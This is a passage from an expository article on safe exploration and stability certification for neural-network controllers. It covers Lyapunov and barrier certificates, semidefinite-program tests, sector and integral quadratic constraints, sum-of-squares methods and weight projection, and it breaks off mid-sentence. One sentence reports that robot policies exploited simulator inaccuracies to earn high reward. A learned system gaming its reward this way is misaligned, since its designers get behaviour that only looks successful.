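# Safe exploration and stability certification for learned controllers

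## What stability and safety mean for a controller that learns

A learned controller is a rule, usually a neural network, that learns by trial and error how to steer a physical or simulated system. Stability certification means proving that the controller returns the system to its intended state. Safe exploration means limiting the trial and error so that it doesn't destroy the system. Control theory traditionally derives guarantees from a model of the system, while reinforcement learning learns from data and can adapt to many conditions, but mostly without guarantees. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) reviews attempts to combine the two.

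The plant is the system being controlled, such as a pendulum, a vehicle or a power grid. At each time step t it has a state xₜ, the numbers that affect what happens next (for a pendulum, its angle and angular speed). The controller reads the state and returns an input uₜ = π(xₜ), such as a motor torque. The plant then moves to xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), and the cycle repeats. The plant and controller together form the closed loop. The target state is the one where the plant should settle, which for a balancing pendulum is upright and still. By convention, the target state is the origin of the coordinate system.

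In reinforcement learning, the controller is called the policy. The designer writes a reward function that scores every step, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to raise the expected sum of γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ ≤ 1 is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. To find out which adjustments help, the algorithm has to try inputs that the current policy would not choose. The simplest form of this exploration adds random noise eₜ to the policy's output, so the input is uₜ = π(xₜ) + eₜ.

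### Exploration breaks things, and reward does not show it

Reinforcement learning aims for a good policy in the long run, but the policies along the way can be bad enough to break the plant (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017, *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*). The paper's example is a self-driving car, which would almost certainly crash if it explored by taking random actions. Slower damage is also common. The robot in *The Open Ant* (2026) was meant for learning directly on hardware, with large motors for its size and joint limits that keep its parts from colliding, but it still wore holes in its feet while it learned.

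Harm during training therefore needs to be counted separately. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which uses a recovery controller to catch a robot before it falls, reports falls during training separately from the reward the policy earns once the recovery controller is off. The falls are simulated, and the method reduces their number without ruling them out.

A high reward does not guarantee that a policy is stable. Rudolf Kalman made this point in 1960, in a passage that *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control* (2022) quotes before showing locally optimal policies that make some trajectories oscillate and drift. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example, using a linear plant with two state variables and a quadratic cost. A formula gives the exact optimum, so poor learning cannot explain the instability. Without control, the plant is stable,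 with eigenvalues (the factors by which its natural motions multiply at each step) of 0.97 and −0.97. For discount factors from 0.02 to 0.12, the optimal controller makes it unstable.

A discounted quadratic cost stays finite as long as the state grows by less than a factor of 1/√γ per step, so at γ = 0.1 the state can triple at every step. Stability returns once γ is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the plant. Even at γ = 0.99, the cost can stay finite while the state grows by 0.5 per cent per step, or roughly 150-fold over a thousand steps.

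Deep networks show a subtler version of this problem. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained three standard algorithms on seven simulated tasks and measured how fast two almost identical starting states drift apart. On Cartpole Balance, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, Dreamer V3 earned high rewards, but the closed-loop system never settled. Its state kept circling inside a high-reward region, and a difference of 10⁻⁴ at the start grew into a quite different path. The other two algorithms, SAC and TD3, did settle. All three produced chaotic motion on the walking and running tasks, but that is weaker evidence about stability in the sense used here, because a walking robot has no single state to return to.

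### Stability and how to prove it

Almost every idea in this subject can be illustrated with a plant that has one state variable: x⁺ = 1.1x + u, where x⁺ is the next state. Without control, any deviation from zero grows by ten per cent a step. If the controller is u = −kx, with the gain k as its only weight, the closed loop is x⁺ = (1.1 − k)x.

A closed loop is exponentially stable if there are constants c > 0 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that

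‖xₜ‖ ≤ c ρᵗ ‖x₀‖

for every starting state x₀ near the target and every t. In the example xₜ = (1.1 − k)ᵗx₀, so c = 1 and ρ = |1.1 − k|, which is below 1 exactly when k lies between 0.1 and 2.1. At k = 0.1 the state freezes where it is. At k = 2.1 it flips sign for ever without shrinking, and outside the range it grows. For a linear closed loop x⁺ = Mx with several state variables the condition is that every eigenvalue of M has magnitude below 1, a standard result that Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, set out with its relatives.

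With a neural network in the loop nobody can write down a formula for xₜ. A Lyapunov function makes that unnecessary. It is an energy-like function V of the state with V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 elsewhere, and V(x⁺) < V(x) along the closed loop. To get the exponential rate one needs slightly more, and Shang, Cortés and Zheng (2025), in *On the Exponential Stability of Koopman Model Predictive Control*, state it with three positive constants:

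α₁‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ α₂‖x‖² and V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ −α₃‖x‖².

The upper bound on V turns the second condition into V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − α₃/α₂)V(x), so V shrinks by a fixed factor each step. The lower bound then forces the state toward zero as V shrinks, so this single-step inequality is enough to satisfy the definition, with c = √(α₂/α₁) and ρ = √(1 − α₃/α₂).

In the example, choosing V(x) = x² gives V(x⁺) − V(x) = ((1.1 − k)² − 1)x², which is negative for every nonzero x exactly when 0.1 < k < 2.1. The explicit solution gives the same range.

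Here V is a certificate, a mathematical object whose checked properties prove stability or safety under stated assumptions. For any linear closed loop x⁺ = Mx, one can look for a certificate of the form V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues and MᵀPM − P has only negative eigenvalues. Such a P exists if and only if the loop is stable. This condition is a linear matrix inequality, which the semidefinite tests in the next section use. Outside the linear case, a failed search usually doesn't prove that the loop is unstable, and even in the linear case, a badly chosen V can fail to certify a stable loop. In the example of de Brusse and colleagues, a test from the earlier literature that uses the optimal discounted cost as V passes only for discount factors of 0.97 and above, although the loop is stable for all discount factors above 0.12. The gap between what is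 stable and what a method can certify is called the method's conservatism.

Real motors have limits, so stability holds only locally. Suppose the input in the example can never exceed 1 in size. At x = 12 the strongest correction gives 13.2 − 1 = 12.2, and the state keeps growing whatever the controller does. With k = 1.1 and the input clipped to the limit, the state returns to zero if and only if it starts with |x| < 10. This interval is the region of attraction, {x₀ : xₜ → 0 as t → ∞}. The region can rarely be found exactly for a larger plant, so Berkenkamp and colleagues use the standard substitute, a level set {x : V(x) ≤ c}. If V decreases at every nonzero state in the set, the whole set lies in the region of attraction. In the example, V = x² works for any c below 100.

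Such a level set S is also forward-invariant, meaning that x₀ ∈ S implies xₜ ∈ S for all t ≥ 0. This holds because the closed-loop state could leave S only if V increased.

In the example without the input limit, the controller can learn its gain k by gradient descent on the cost J(k), the undiscounted sum of x² + u² over all steps. Starting from x₀ = 1, this cost is (1 + k²)/(1 − (1.1 − k)²). At k = 0.2 the loop is stable but sluggish, and the slope of J is about −49.8. A gradient step of size 0.01 moves k to 0.70, almost exactly the best value. A step of size 0.05, in the same correct direction, moves k to 2.69. The closed loop then becomes x⁺ = −1.59x, and a deviation grows a hundredfold in ten steps.

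For linear plants with a quadratic cost, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies*, give a condition that rules this out. The undiscounted cost rises to infinity at the edge of the stabilizing set, so gradient descent from a stabilizing gain stays inside the set if the step size is at most 1/L, where L bounds the curvature of the cost over all gains whose cost is no higher than the initial gain's. Starting from k = 0.2, this limit is about 0.001, while the step size that destabilizes the loop is about 0.038. A discounted cost may not rise to infinity at the edge. With γ = 0.9, the cost in the example remains finite from k = 0.046 to k = 2.154, a range that extends past the edge of stability on both sides.

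### Safety is a different property

Stability concerns where the state ends up, while safety concerns the states it passes through on the way. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) defines a closed loop as safe if no trajectory from the permitted starting states ever enters a given unsafe set. But *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2025) counts stability as one of several notions of safety, and Berkenkamp and colleagues define safety as staying within the region of attraction. Below, safety means staying out of the unsafe set.

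Neither stability nor safety implies the other. With a wall at x = −0.5 and k = 2, the example's closed loop x⁺ = −0.9x is exponentially stable, but its first step from x = 1 takes the state past the wall to −0.9. With k = 0.1, the state stays where it started, so it is safe but gets no closer to the target. *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates this independence with phase plots. A single certificate can still establish both properties on a smaller set. With k = 2, for example, the states with |x| < 0.5 form a forward-invariant set that does not touch the wall.

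A system can be in an allowed state and still be unsafe. Suppose the input limit is again 1 and every state up to |x| = 20 is allowed. Starting from x = 15, the state moves to 15.5, then 16.05, and passes 20 on the eighth step, even under full correction. For this reason, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) defines safety through forward invariance, as a property of the closed loop and not of the plant alone.

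The usual safety certificate is a barrier function h, which is at most 0 on the safe set and positive outside it. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) gives the discrete-time condition as h(x⁺) ≤ (1 − η)h(x), where x⁺ is the next state and η is between 0 and 1. If h(x) is at most 0, so is h(x⁺), so a state that starts in the safe set never leaves it, but the condition does not make the state move towards the target.

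### Final controller, every controller, every action

A proof about the final controller covers deployment but not training. That may be enough for a policy that learns in simulation. On hardware, the guarantee has to cover every controller the algorithm tries, including those it tries between updates. Some methods estimate the gradient by running the plant with randomly shifted weights, and Hu and colleagues note that the shifted controllers must also stabilize the plant. For example, a trial shift of −0.15 from k = 0.2 makes the loop unstable.

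If a controller's weights change while the plant is running, the system can be unstable even when each controller in the sequence is stable on its own. Suppose one controller yields the closed loop (x, y)⁺ = (2y, 0) and another yields (0, 2x). Either one alone brings any state to zero within two steps. Alternating them, starting with the second, takes (1, 0) to (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8). A single Lyapunov function that decreases under every controller in use rules this out. In the scalar example, V = x² does this for any sequence of gains in a range such as 0.2 to 2.

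Adding exploration noise e to the control input, so that u = −kx + e, makes the closed loop x⁺ = (1.1 − k)x + e. At k = 0.2, noise no larger than 0.1 can push the state close to 1, because the loop removes only a tenth of the accumulated deviation at each step. If states beyond 0.5 are forbidden, this noise can cause a violation even though the controller is certified stable. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no bound on the state is certain to hold. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore require both that a policy update not shrink the region of attraction and that an exploratory action not carry the state out of it.

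*Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning* (Jin and Lavaei, 2018) handles changing weights and noise together. For any policy that varies over time inside a certified set, it bounds the total energy of the plant's output by a constant times the energy of the exploration noise. The result assumes that the linear part of the plant is already stable and that the noise has finite total energy, so the noise must die away. Because it sets no limit on any particular state, it guarantees stability during exploration but not safety.

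### Where a guarantee can enter

Learning offers five places to intervene, and the place largely settles how much a guarantee can cover.

| Place | What happens there | What it can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The controller's formula yields a stabilizing rule for any weights | Every controller tried |
| Weight update | The algorithm limits or corrects a step that would leave the certified set | Every controller tried |
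| Individual action | A safety filter changes an input that would break a safety condition | Every action, noise included |
| Training objective | A penalty makes unstable or unsafe behaviour costly | No controller for certain |
| Check after training | A proof, or a search for counterexamples, on the finished weights | The final controller |

The right-hand column gives the best case. A filter with a poor model of the plant will let bad actions through, and many guarantees hold only with a stated probability. *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems* (2024) stresses a practical advantage of building stability into the architecture: the controller is stable even if someone halts training at any moment or the optimizer gets stuck at a poor local minimum. However, this approach restricts the choice of controllers, and the proof still depends on a model of the plant.

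Checking a controller after training doesn't require changing the learning algorithm, so it is the easiest approach to add to existing practice. It also moves the trial and error into a simulator. In early experiments with *The Open Ant*, policies exploited the simulator's inaccuracies and earned high rewards with a behaviour that the physical robot could not reproduce. A certificate computed from the simulator's equations can likewise fail to hold on the real machine unless it accounts for the difference between the two.

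## Testing a trained controller with a semidefinite program

Once training has fixed the controller's weights, an engineer with a model of the plant may want to know whether the closed loop is stable. If the controller is linear, the engineer can check the eigenvalues of one matrix. For a neural network, the Lyapunov condition must hold at infinitely many states, and it contains the network's activation functions, usually tanh or ReLU, which is max(0, z).

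The usual approach is to replace each activation function with an inequality that it satisfies. The test then becomes a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex optimization problem whose constraints are linear matrix inequalities (LMIs). Each LMI requires a symmetric matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns to have no negative eigenvalues. Because the problem is convex, a solver cannot get stuck at a poor local optimum, as training can.

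### From a network to a matrix inequality

The first step separates the weights from the activations. Apart from its activations, a network only multiplies by weights and adds. Collect the outputs of all its neurons in one vector η and their inputs in another vector z. Leaving biases aside for the moment, the controller is

η = φ(z), z = Wη + Uy, u = Ky + Vη.

Here y = Cx is the measurement, φ applies the activation to each entry, and W holds the weights from neuron to neuron. U and V hold the input and output weights, and K is an optional linear path that bypasses the neurons. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, separate ordinary layered networks in this way. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, use the general form, where W may also contain loops. With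 a linear plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu, the next state is

x⁺ = (A + BKC)x + BVη,

which is linear in x and η together. Write s for the stacked vector (x, η) and F for the matrix that gives x⁺ = Fs.

The second step replaces each activation by a sector bound, the statement that its graph lies between two lines through the origin. If the lines have slopes α and β, this means

(η − αz)(βz − η) ≥ 0.

Both tanh and ReLU satisfy the inequality with α = 0 and β = 1, but so do η = 0, η = z/2 and an activation that changes from one step to the next. A proof that uses only the inequality in place of the activation function has to cover all of these, which causes most of the method's conservatism.

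The third step combines the inequalities with the Lyapunov condition. Take V(x) = xᵀPx and ask that V shrink by a factor ρ² at each step. This only has to hold for pairs (x, η) that satisfy the sector bounds. So give each neuron i a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and require

V(x⁺) − ρ²V(x) + Σ 2λᵢ(ηᵢ − αᵢzᵢ)(βᵢzᵢ − ηᵢ) ≤ 0

for all x and η whatsoever. Wherever the sector bounds hold, the sum is at least zero, so V(x⁺) − ρ²V(x) must be zero or less.

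Since the left side is a quadratic form in s, "for all x and η" becomes a statement about a single matrix:

FᵀPF − ρ²XᵀPX + M_Λ ⪯ 0.

X picks x out of s, Λ is the diagonal matrix of multipliers, M_Λ is the matrix of the sum, and ⪯ 0 means "has no positive eigenvalue". This is Calafiore and El Ghaoui's stability condition. For a fixed ρ it is linear in P and Λ, so an SDP solver can search for a P with positive eigenvalues and a Λ with no negative entries. If it finds them for some ρ below 1, then xₖᵀPxₖ ≤ ρ²ᵏx₀ᵀPx₀ from every starting state, so the system is globally exponentially stable. Repeating the search with smaller values of ρ gives the best rate the method can prove.

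Biases may move the equilibrium away from the origin, so the proof is written in terms of deviations from the equilibrium, and the sector bound has to hold for differences between two inputs. Tanh and ReLU also satisfy this stronger bound because their slopes stay between 0 and 1, so the matrix test stays the same.

### One neuron, by hand

The smallest example has a plant x⁺ = 0.5x + u and a controller u = c·tanh(x), so the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.5x + c·tanh(x). With one state variable, P only sets the scale, so we can set P = 1. Writing η for tanh(x) and expanding (0.5x + cη)² − ρ²x² + 2λη(x − η) gives a two-by-two matrix with 0.25 − ρ² and c² − 2λ on the diagonal and 0.5c + λ off the diagonal.

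For c = −0.4, setting λ = 0.2 makes the off-diagonal entries zero and the second diagonal entry −0.24. The matrix then has no positive eigenvalue as long as ρ is at least 0.5, so the test certifies ρ = 0.5. No smaller factor works for all starting states, because tanh never exceeds 1, so a very large state shrinks by almost exactly half.

For c = 0.6, no λ works. Even at ρ = 1, the entries would have to satisfy 0.75(2λ − 0.36) ≥ (0.3 + λ)², or λ² − 0.9λ + 0.36 ≤ 0, but the left side of the second inequality is never below about 0.16. The loop is in fact unstable at zero. Near zero, tanh(x) is close to x, so the loop multiplies small deviations by about 1.1. They grow until tanh flattens, and the state settles near 0.79 or −0.79 instead of 0.

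The test is exact for this loop. Some λ works if and only if c lies between −1.5 and 0.5, and the loop is exponentially stable for exactly those values of c.

### Equilibrium layers

In a layered network, W only sends signals forward, so the controller can compute η one layer at a time. If W contains loops, η appears on both sides of η = φ(Wη + Uy), and the controller must solve this equation at every call. A layer defined this way is called an equilibrium layer, and its equation may have no solution or several. For example, one ReLU neuron with W = 2 gives η = max(0, 2η + y), which has no solution at y = 1 and two solutions, η = 0 and η = 1, at y = −1.

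The Lyapunov argument takes a unique η for granted, so Calafiore and El Ghaoui add a separate test for it:

λ_pf(|W|) < 1.

Here |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W, and λ_pf is its largest (Perron–Frobenius) eigenvalue. Neither tanh nor ReLU ever increases the distance between two inputs. If |W| passes the test, the map η ↦ φ(Wη + Uy) brings any two different values of η closer together in a suitably weighted norm, so it has exactly one fixed point. A layered network always passes, because its λ_pf is zero. A simpler and stricter check is that the absolute values in each row of W add up to less than 1.

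The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A single ReLU neuron with W = −2 fails it, although its equation always has exactly one solution, which is y/3 for positive y and 0 otherwise.

Calafiore and El Ghaoui work through an example with the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, which is unstable without control, and a controller whose two leaky-ReLU neurons, max(z, 0.5z), feed back into themselves and each other. The neurons' sector runs from 0.5 to 1, and λ_pf(|W|) is 0.5. A companion LMI bounds the discounted cost, the sum of 0.98ᵏ(xₖ² + 0.05uₖ²), by x₀ᵀPx₀. Because solvers work in finite precision, Calafiore and El Ghaoui round P to 1.3006 and both multipliers to 0.7749, then check the matrix again. Its largest eigenvalue is still negative, at −2.23 × 10⁻⁵.

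The certified cost is 1.3006x₀², about 21 per cent above the exact cost of 1.0744x₀². The gap arises because the sector bounds treat the two neurons as independent. At any nonzero state, one neuron has slope 1 and the other has slope 0.5, but the bounds also allow both to have slope 0.5 at once. A controller with both slopes at 0.5 would leave 46 per cent of the state after each step, whereas the real one leaves less than 2 per cent. The cost of this weaker controller is exactly the certified bound.

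### Local sectors

A sector that starts at slope 0 causes a worse problem because it allows every neuron to output zero. The LMI is then feasible only if A + BKC is stable by itself. Without the linear path K, a tanh or ReLU controller for an unstable plant therefore always fails the global test, however well it works.

The global test certifies no starting state of the loop x⁺ = 1.1x − 0.6·tanh(x), although every start with |x| below about 6 converges to zero. The first diagonal entry of the loop's test matrix is 1.21 − ρ², which is positive for every ρ below 1 and does not depend on λ, so no choice of λ makes the test pass. The loop is not globally stable, because the controller can reduce |x| by at most 0.6 per step, and a state with |x| above about 6 diverges.

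Yin and colleagues address this with local sectors. If z stays between −v and v, then tanh(z) lies above the line of slope tanh(v)/v for positive z, and below it for negative z. For |x| up to 3, the lower slope is 0.33 instead of 0. The closed loop then multiplies the state by a factor between 0.5 and 0.90, and the LMI certifies a decay factor of about 0.90 with λ ≈ 0.81. The interval from −3 to 3 is a level set of V = x², so the state never leaves the range where the sector holds.

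A wider range gives a larger certified region but a slower certified decay:

| Sector holds for x up to ± | Lower slope | Certified decay factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 5.9 | 0.17 | 0.998 |

For a network with several layers, the method assumes a bound on the first layer's inputs. It uses the activation function to bound that layer's outputs, then uses the weights to bound the next layer's inputs, and repeats this through the last layer. The range of each neuron's inputs determines its sector. Additional LMIs keep the ellipsoid {x : xᵀPx ≤ 1} inside the region where the first bound holds.

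The argument is a proof by induction, so it is not circular. While the state is in the ellipsoid, the sectors hold, so V decreases and the next state is also in the ellipsoid. The ellipsoid is therefore forward-invariant and lies inside the region of attraction. The solver looks for a large ellipsoid by minimizing the trace of P. The starting bound involves the same trade-off as in the table, so Yin and colleagues suggest trying a range of values and keeping the one that gives the largest region.

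Local sectors help less with ReLU. If a neuron's input is zero at the equilibrium, any interval around zero contains both the flat and sloping parts of the ReLU, so the sector still runs from 0 to 1. But if a bias keeps the neuron clearly on or off at the equilibrium, a sector centred there can shrink to a single line.

When the input is limited, a nonlinear controller can do better than any linear one. Calafiore and El Ghaoui prove this for the plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u with |u| ≤ 1 and starting states spread evenly from −1 to 1. A network of two ReLU neurons computes u = −1.5x and clips it to the limits. Its expected sum of x² is 0.361, compared with at least 0.417 for every linear controller that stays within the limit, including those with memory. The network cannot pass the global test, because no controller can bring a state beyond ±2 back to zero. On the interval from −1 to 1, though, clipping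 removes at most a third of the intended input, and a local sector bound certifies that the state at least halves at every step.

### Uncertain and nonlinear plants

So far the plant has been linear and known exactly. To relax this, Yin and colleagues split it into a known linear part and a block Δ that contains everything else, with input signal p and output signal q. The test needs no formula for Δ. It needs an integral quadratic constraint (IQC), an inequality of the form

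Σₖ r(k)ᵀMr(k) ≥ 0, summed from step 0 to any later step N,

where r is the output of a chosen linear filter fed with p and q, and M is a symmetric matrix. A sector bound is the simplest IQC, since it holds at every single step and needs no filter. With a filter, the inequality can link different times, which makes it possible to describe a delay or an actuator with dynamics of its own. An "off-by-one" IQC, for example, links a neuron's input and output at one step with those at the next. This uses the fact that tanh has a limited slope everywhere, which an ordinary sector bound leaves out.

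The IQC adds one term to the LMI, and the filter's state is appended to the plant's state. If the solver finds a solution, the loop is stable for every Δ that satisfies the IQC, and the same ellipsoid of starting states is safe for every such Δ.

For example, suppose the plant's coefficient in the one-neuron loop is 0.5 + δ, where δ is unknown but at most 0.3 in size, and c is still −0.4. The unknown part q = δx satisfies q² ≤ 0.09x². Adding this inequality with a multiplier of 2.67, along with λ = 0.32 for the neuron, certifies a decay factor of 0.8 for every such δ.

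If the true plant lies outside the assumed set, the theorem does not apply and no longer guarantees stability. At δ = 0.4 the loop is still stable, but at δ = 0.6 every trajectory that starts beyond about 4 diverges, while those that start closer to zero converge. A few successful trials on the real machine would therefore not reveal that the assumed set is wrong. The SDP does not check whether the set contains the real plant, so evidence for that has to come from physics or measurement.

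An IQC can also replace a known nonlinearity. Yin and colleagues apply this to an inverted pendulum with a torque limit of 0.7 newton-metres. The controller, trained by reinforcement learning, is a network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons. Gravity enters through sin θ, where θ is the angle from upright. They write sin θ as θ minus a remainder and treat the remainder as Δ. For angles up to 0.73 radians (about 42 degrees), the remainder lies in the sector from 0 to 0.087. They use a separate sector for the torque limit. The resulting ellipse of starting states lies inside the assumed range of angles, which confirms the assumption.

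Talukder and Kumar (2021), in *Robust Stability of Neural-Network Controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, raise two objections to IQC tests. The first is that the nonlinearity needs a global bound, but the pendulum example avoids this by using a bound that holds only up to 0.73 radians. The second, which is harder to answer, is that the tests assume a known equilibrium that does not move when the plant changes. Yin and colleagues do require Δ to output zero at the origin for every plant in the set, yet a fault in a power grid or a new payload on a quadcopter can move the equilibrium. Talukder and Kumar's condition lets each version of the plant have its own equilibrium and proves convergence to it.

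The same kind of inequality works for plants in which the state multiplies the input. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) derives LMIs for such plants, but these conditions are more conservative.

### Polynomial plants and exact activations

For plants with polynomial dynamics, sums of squares can avoid much of this loss. A polynomial such as 2x² − 2xy + y² can never be negative, because it equals x² + (x − y)². Finding such a decomposition is itself an SDP, because a polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals b(x)ᵀQb(x), where b(x) is a list of monomials and Q is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. However, some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares.

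Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, uses this to test ReLU controllers without approximating them. The output y of a ReLU neuron with input z is the only number that satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0.

These conditions allow only the graph, whereas the sector bound would allow everything between the two lines. The test then looks for a polynomial V that is never negative and that falls by at least ‖x‖² at each step, wherever the conditions of the network and the plant hold. As before, multipliers attach the conditions to the inequality, but they are now polynomials too. V may also depend on the outputs of the hidden neurons, so as a function of x it can consist of several polynomial pieces, whereas the earlier tests allow only a V whose level sets are ellipsoids. Raising the degree of the polynomials improves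 the chance of finding a certificate but enlarges the SDP.

A small change to the decrease condition on V accounts for disturbances w. If V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ −‖x‖² + γ‖w‖² and V(x) ≥ ‖x‖², then a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded deviation.

In Korda's experiments with random linear plants and ReLU networks, every stable loop passed the test, even with quadratic polynomials, and every unstable one failed. The stable cases may have been easy, because each plant was stable even without the controller. Korda scaled each plant's matrix so that it shrank every vector, then changed coordinates to hide this. A trained controller often has to stabilize an unstable plant.

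Since tanh satisfies no polynomial equation, the test has to represent it with approximate bounds. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Rational Neural Network Controllers*, measured the effect of these bounds using an inverted pendulum and a controller with five layers of five neurons. With tanh, a sum-of-squares test certified a region of attraction with an area of 0.94 in the plane of angle and angular speed. When they replaced tanh with 4x/(x² + 4), which satisfies a polynomial equation exactly, the certified area rose to 58.

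That is a factor of about 60, but some of that difference may come from the controller rather than the test. The new function is close to tanh near zero, but it peaks at x = 2 and then falls back towards zero, so the second controller behaves differently at large inputs. The two loops behave similarly, though, over the six time steps that the paper simulates.

*Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) replaces tanh and softplus with functions of similar shape. The substitute for tanh is cx/√(1 + c²x²), which rises steadily from −1 to 1. The substitute for softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, is the positive solution y of y(y − x) = c. The paper also extends the test to equilibrium layers and to controllers with memory. A follow-up, *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems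 with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025), explains why exactness matters. An approximate description allows several outputs for the same input, so V must also decrease along trajectories the real system cannot follow.

The other improvement concerns local tests, whose basic conditions can hold even when the system is unstable. Detailleur and colleagues give the unstable system x⁺ = 2x as an example. The function V(x) = (x − 2)²(x + 2)²/5 is never negative, and it decreases at every step from a nonzero state with |x| ≤ 0.5, because V has a peak at the origin and the state is moving away from it. To rule this out, earlier versions of the test solve a second problem, which looks for a level set of V inside the region. But the first problem does not account for the size of that level set, so the certified region may be needlessly small.

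The 2025 method searches for V and a forward-invariant region together. It starts from a small ellipsoid computed from the linearized loop, then alternates between two SDPs. One enlarges the region with its shape held fixed, and the other changes the shape with some of the multipliers held fixed. Each new region contains the previous one.

In the first of the paper's two examples, the test proves global stability for a mass on a spring with a limited input and nonlinear damping. The system's equations contain an equilibrium layer, so earlier sum-of-squares tests, which covered only feedforward networks, did not handle this case.

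The second example is a ReLU network that imitates a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimization problem at each step. The plant has a limited input, and no controller can bring its second state variable back once it exceeds 2. The certified region grew over seven rounds. The final region is smaller than the set of states that the original controller can handle, though it includes some states outside that set. The paper does not compare the region's size with what an older method would certify, so these examples don't show how much the method improves on earlier ones.

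### What no test can decide

Korda proves that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every linear plant and every ReLU controller, whether the plant under that controller is globally asymptotically stable. This kind of stability means that every start converges to the target and that small deviations stay small. Larger polynomials and exact activations therefore cannot settle every case, even with unlimited computing. The result holds even if all the numbers involved are fractions.

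The proof is short because it builds on a 2001 result by Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis. They showed that the question is undecidable for loops of the form x⁺ = sat(Dx), where D is a matrix and sat clips each entry to the range from −1 to 1. Two ReLU neurons can do the clipping:

sat(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1.

Every clipped linear loop can be written as a ReLU controller acting on the simple plant x⁺ = u. An algorithm that decided stability for all ReLU controllers would therefore decide it for all clipped linear loops, which no algorithm can do.

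As a result, no formula can compute from the weights a degree at which the sum-of-squares test is sure to succeed for every stable loop. With such a formula, one could run the test up to that degree, and a failure would prove that the loop is not stable. Some stable loops may need SDPs of unlimited size, and for others every SDP in the sequence may fail. So an engineer whose test has failed cannot tell in general whether the loop is unstable or the polynomials were too simple. Detailleur and colleagues note that deciding stability is NP-hard in general even with a single neuron, so no known algorithm is efficient in every case.

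Despite the theorem, a certificate from a successful test is still a proof. The theorem concerns methods that must work for all loops, so a particular loop or a restricted family may still be easy, as the one-neuron example was. Korda suggests that average-case analysis may describe the problem better than worst-case analysis, given how often the test succeeded.

The theorem is also about global stability, while most real plants only need stability in a bounded region. For that case, Korda proves that if some twice continuously differentiable function W satisfies W(x) ≥ ‖x‖² and decreases by at least ‖x‖² at each step, then on any closed and bounded set some polynomial also satisfies both conditions. The assumption is close to exponential stability, although Korda could not prove that exponential stability alone guarantees such a W. The result gives no bound on the polynomial's degree, so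 after a failed test an engineer still has to choose whether to raise the degree, settle for a smaller region or change the weights.

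## Projecting the weights back after each learning step

When a trained controller fails the test, the engineer has to change its weights, and a failed SDP gives little guidance on how. Weight projection moves the test into the training loop. After each learning step, the algorithm replaces the new weights with the nearest ones it can certify, and the next learning step starts from those.

The one-neuron loop x⁺ = 0.5x + c·tanh(x) has a single weight, c. Suppose every controller must achieve a decay factor of ρ = 0.95. The test passes exactly when c lies between −1.45 and 0.45. If a learning step proposes c = 0.6, which would make the loop unstable at zero, the projection returns 0.45. If the reward still favours larger values, every later step also ends at 0.45, so the limit determines the final weight.

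The nearest point in the certifiable set is easy to find when there is only one weight, because the set is an interval, but the set's shape can make that point hard to find when there are more weights.

### Why the stabilizing weights are not a convex set

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Finding the nearest point of a convex set is an SDP when LMIs describe the set. If the set isn't convex, a solver can get stuck at a point that is nearest only locally.

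The stabilizing weights usually do not form a convex set, even for linear controllers. For example, if a plant with two state variables and two inputs follows x⁺ = u, the controller's weight matrix is also the closed-loop matrix. The loops (x, y)⁺ = (2y, 0) and (x, y)⁺ = (0, 2x) are both stable, although they were used earlier to show that alternating two stable controllers can be unstable. Their average is (x, y)⁺ = (y, x), which is not stable because it keeps swapping the two state values without bringing them to zero.

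The Lyapunov condition for a loop x⁺ = Mx shows where the difficulty comes from. It reads

MᵀPM ⪯ ρ²P,

and both M, which contains the weights, and P are unknown, so the unknowns multiply each other. If P is fixed, the condition says that M shortens every vector by at least the factor ρ, with length measured as √(xᵀPx). Whenever two matrices do this, their average does too, by the triangle inequality. Each P therefore has its own convex set of weights, and the stabilizing set is the union of all of them. In the example, the first loop takes (0, 1) to (2, 0), so its P must satisfy P₂₂ > 4P₁₁. The second loop needs P₁₁ > 4P₂₂. No single P certifies both, so the line between them can leave the union.

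Neurons fit the same pattern after a change of sector. Write φ(v) = v/2 + z/2, where v is a neuron's input. If φ is tanh or ReLU, z always lies between −v and v. Let ζ stack the plant's state and the controller's memory, if it has any. One matrix N then takes (ζ, z) to (ζ⁺, v), and the stability test becomes

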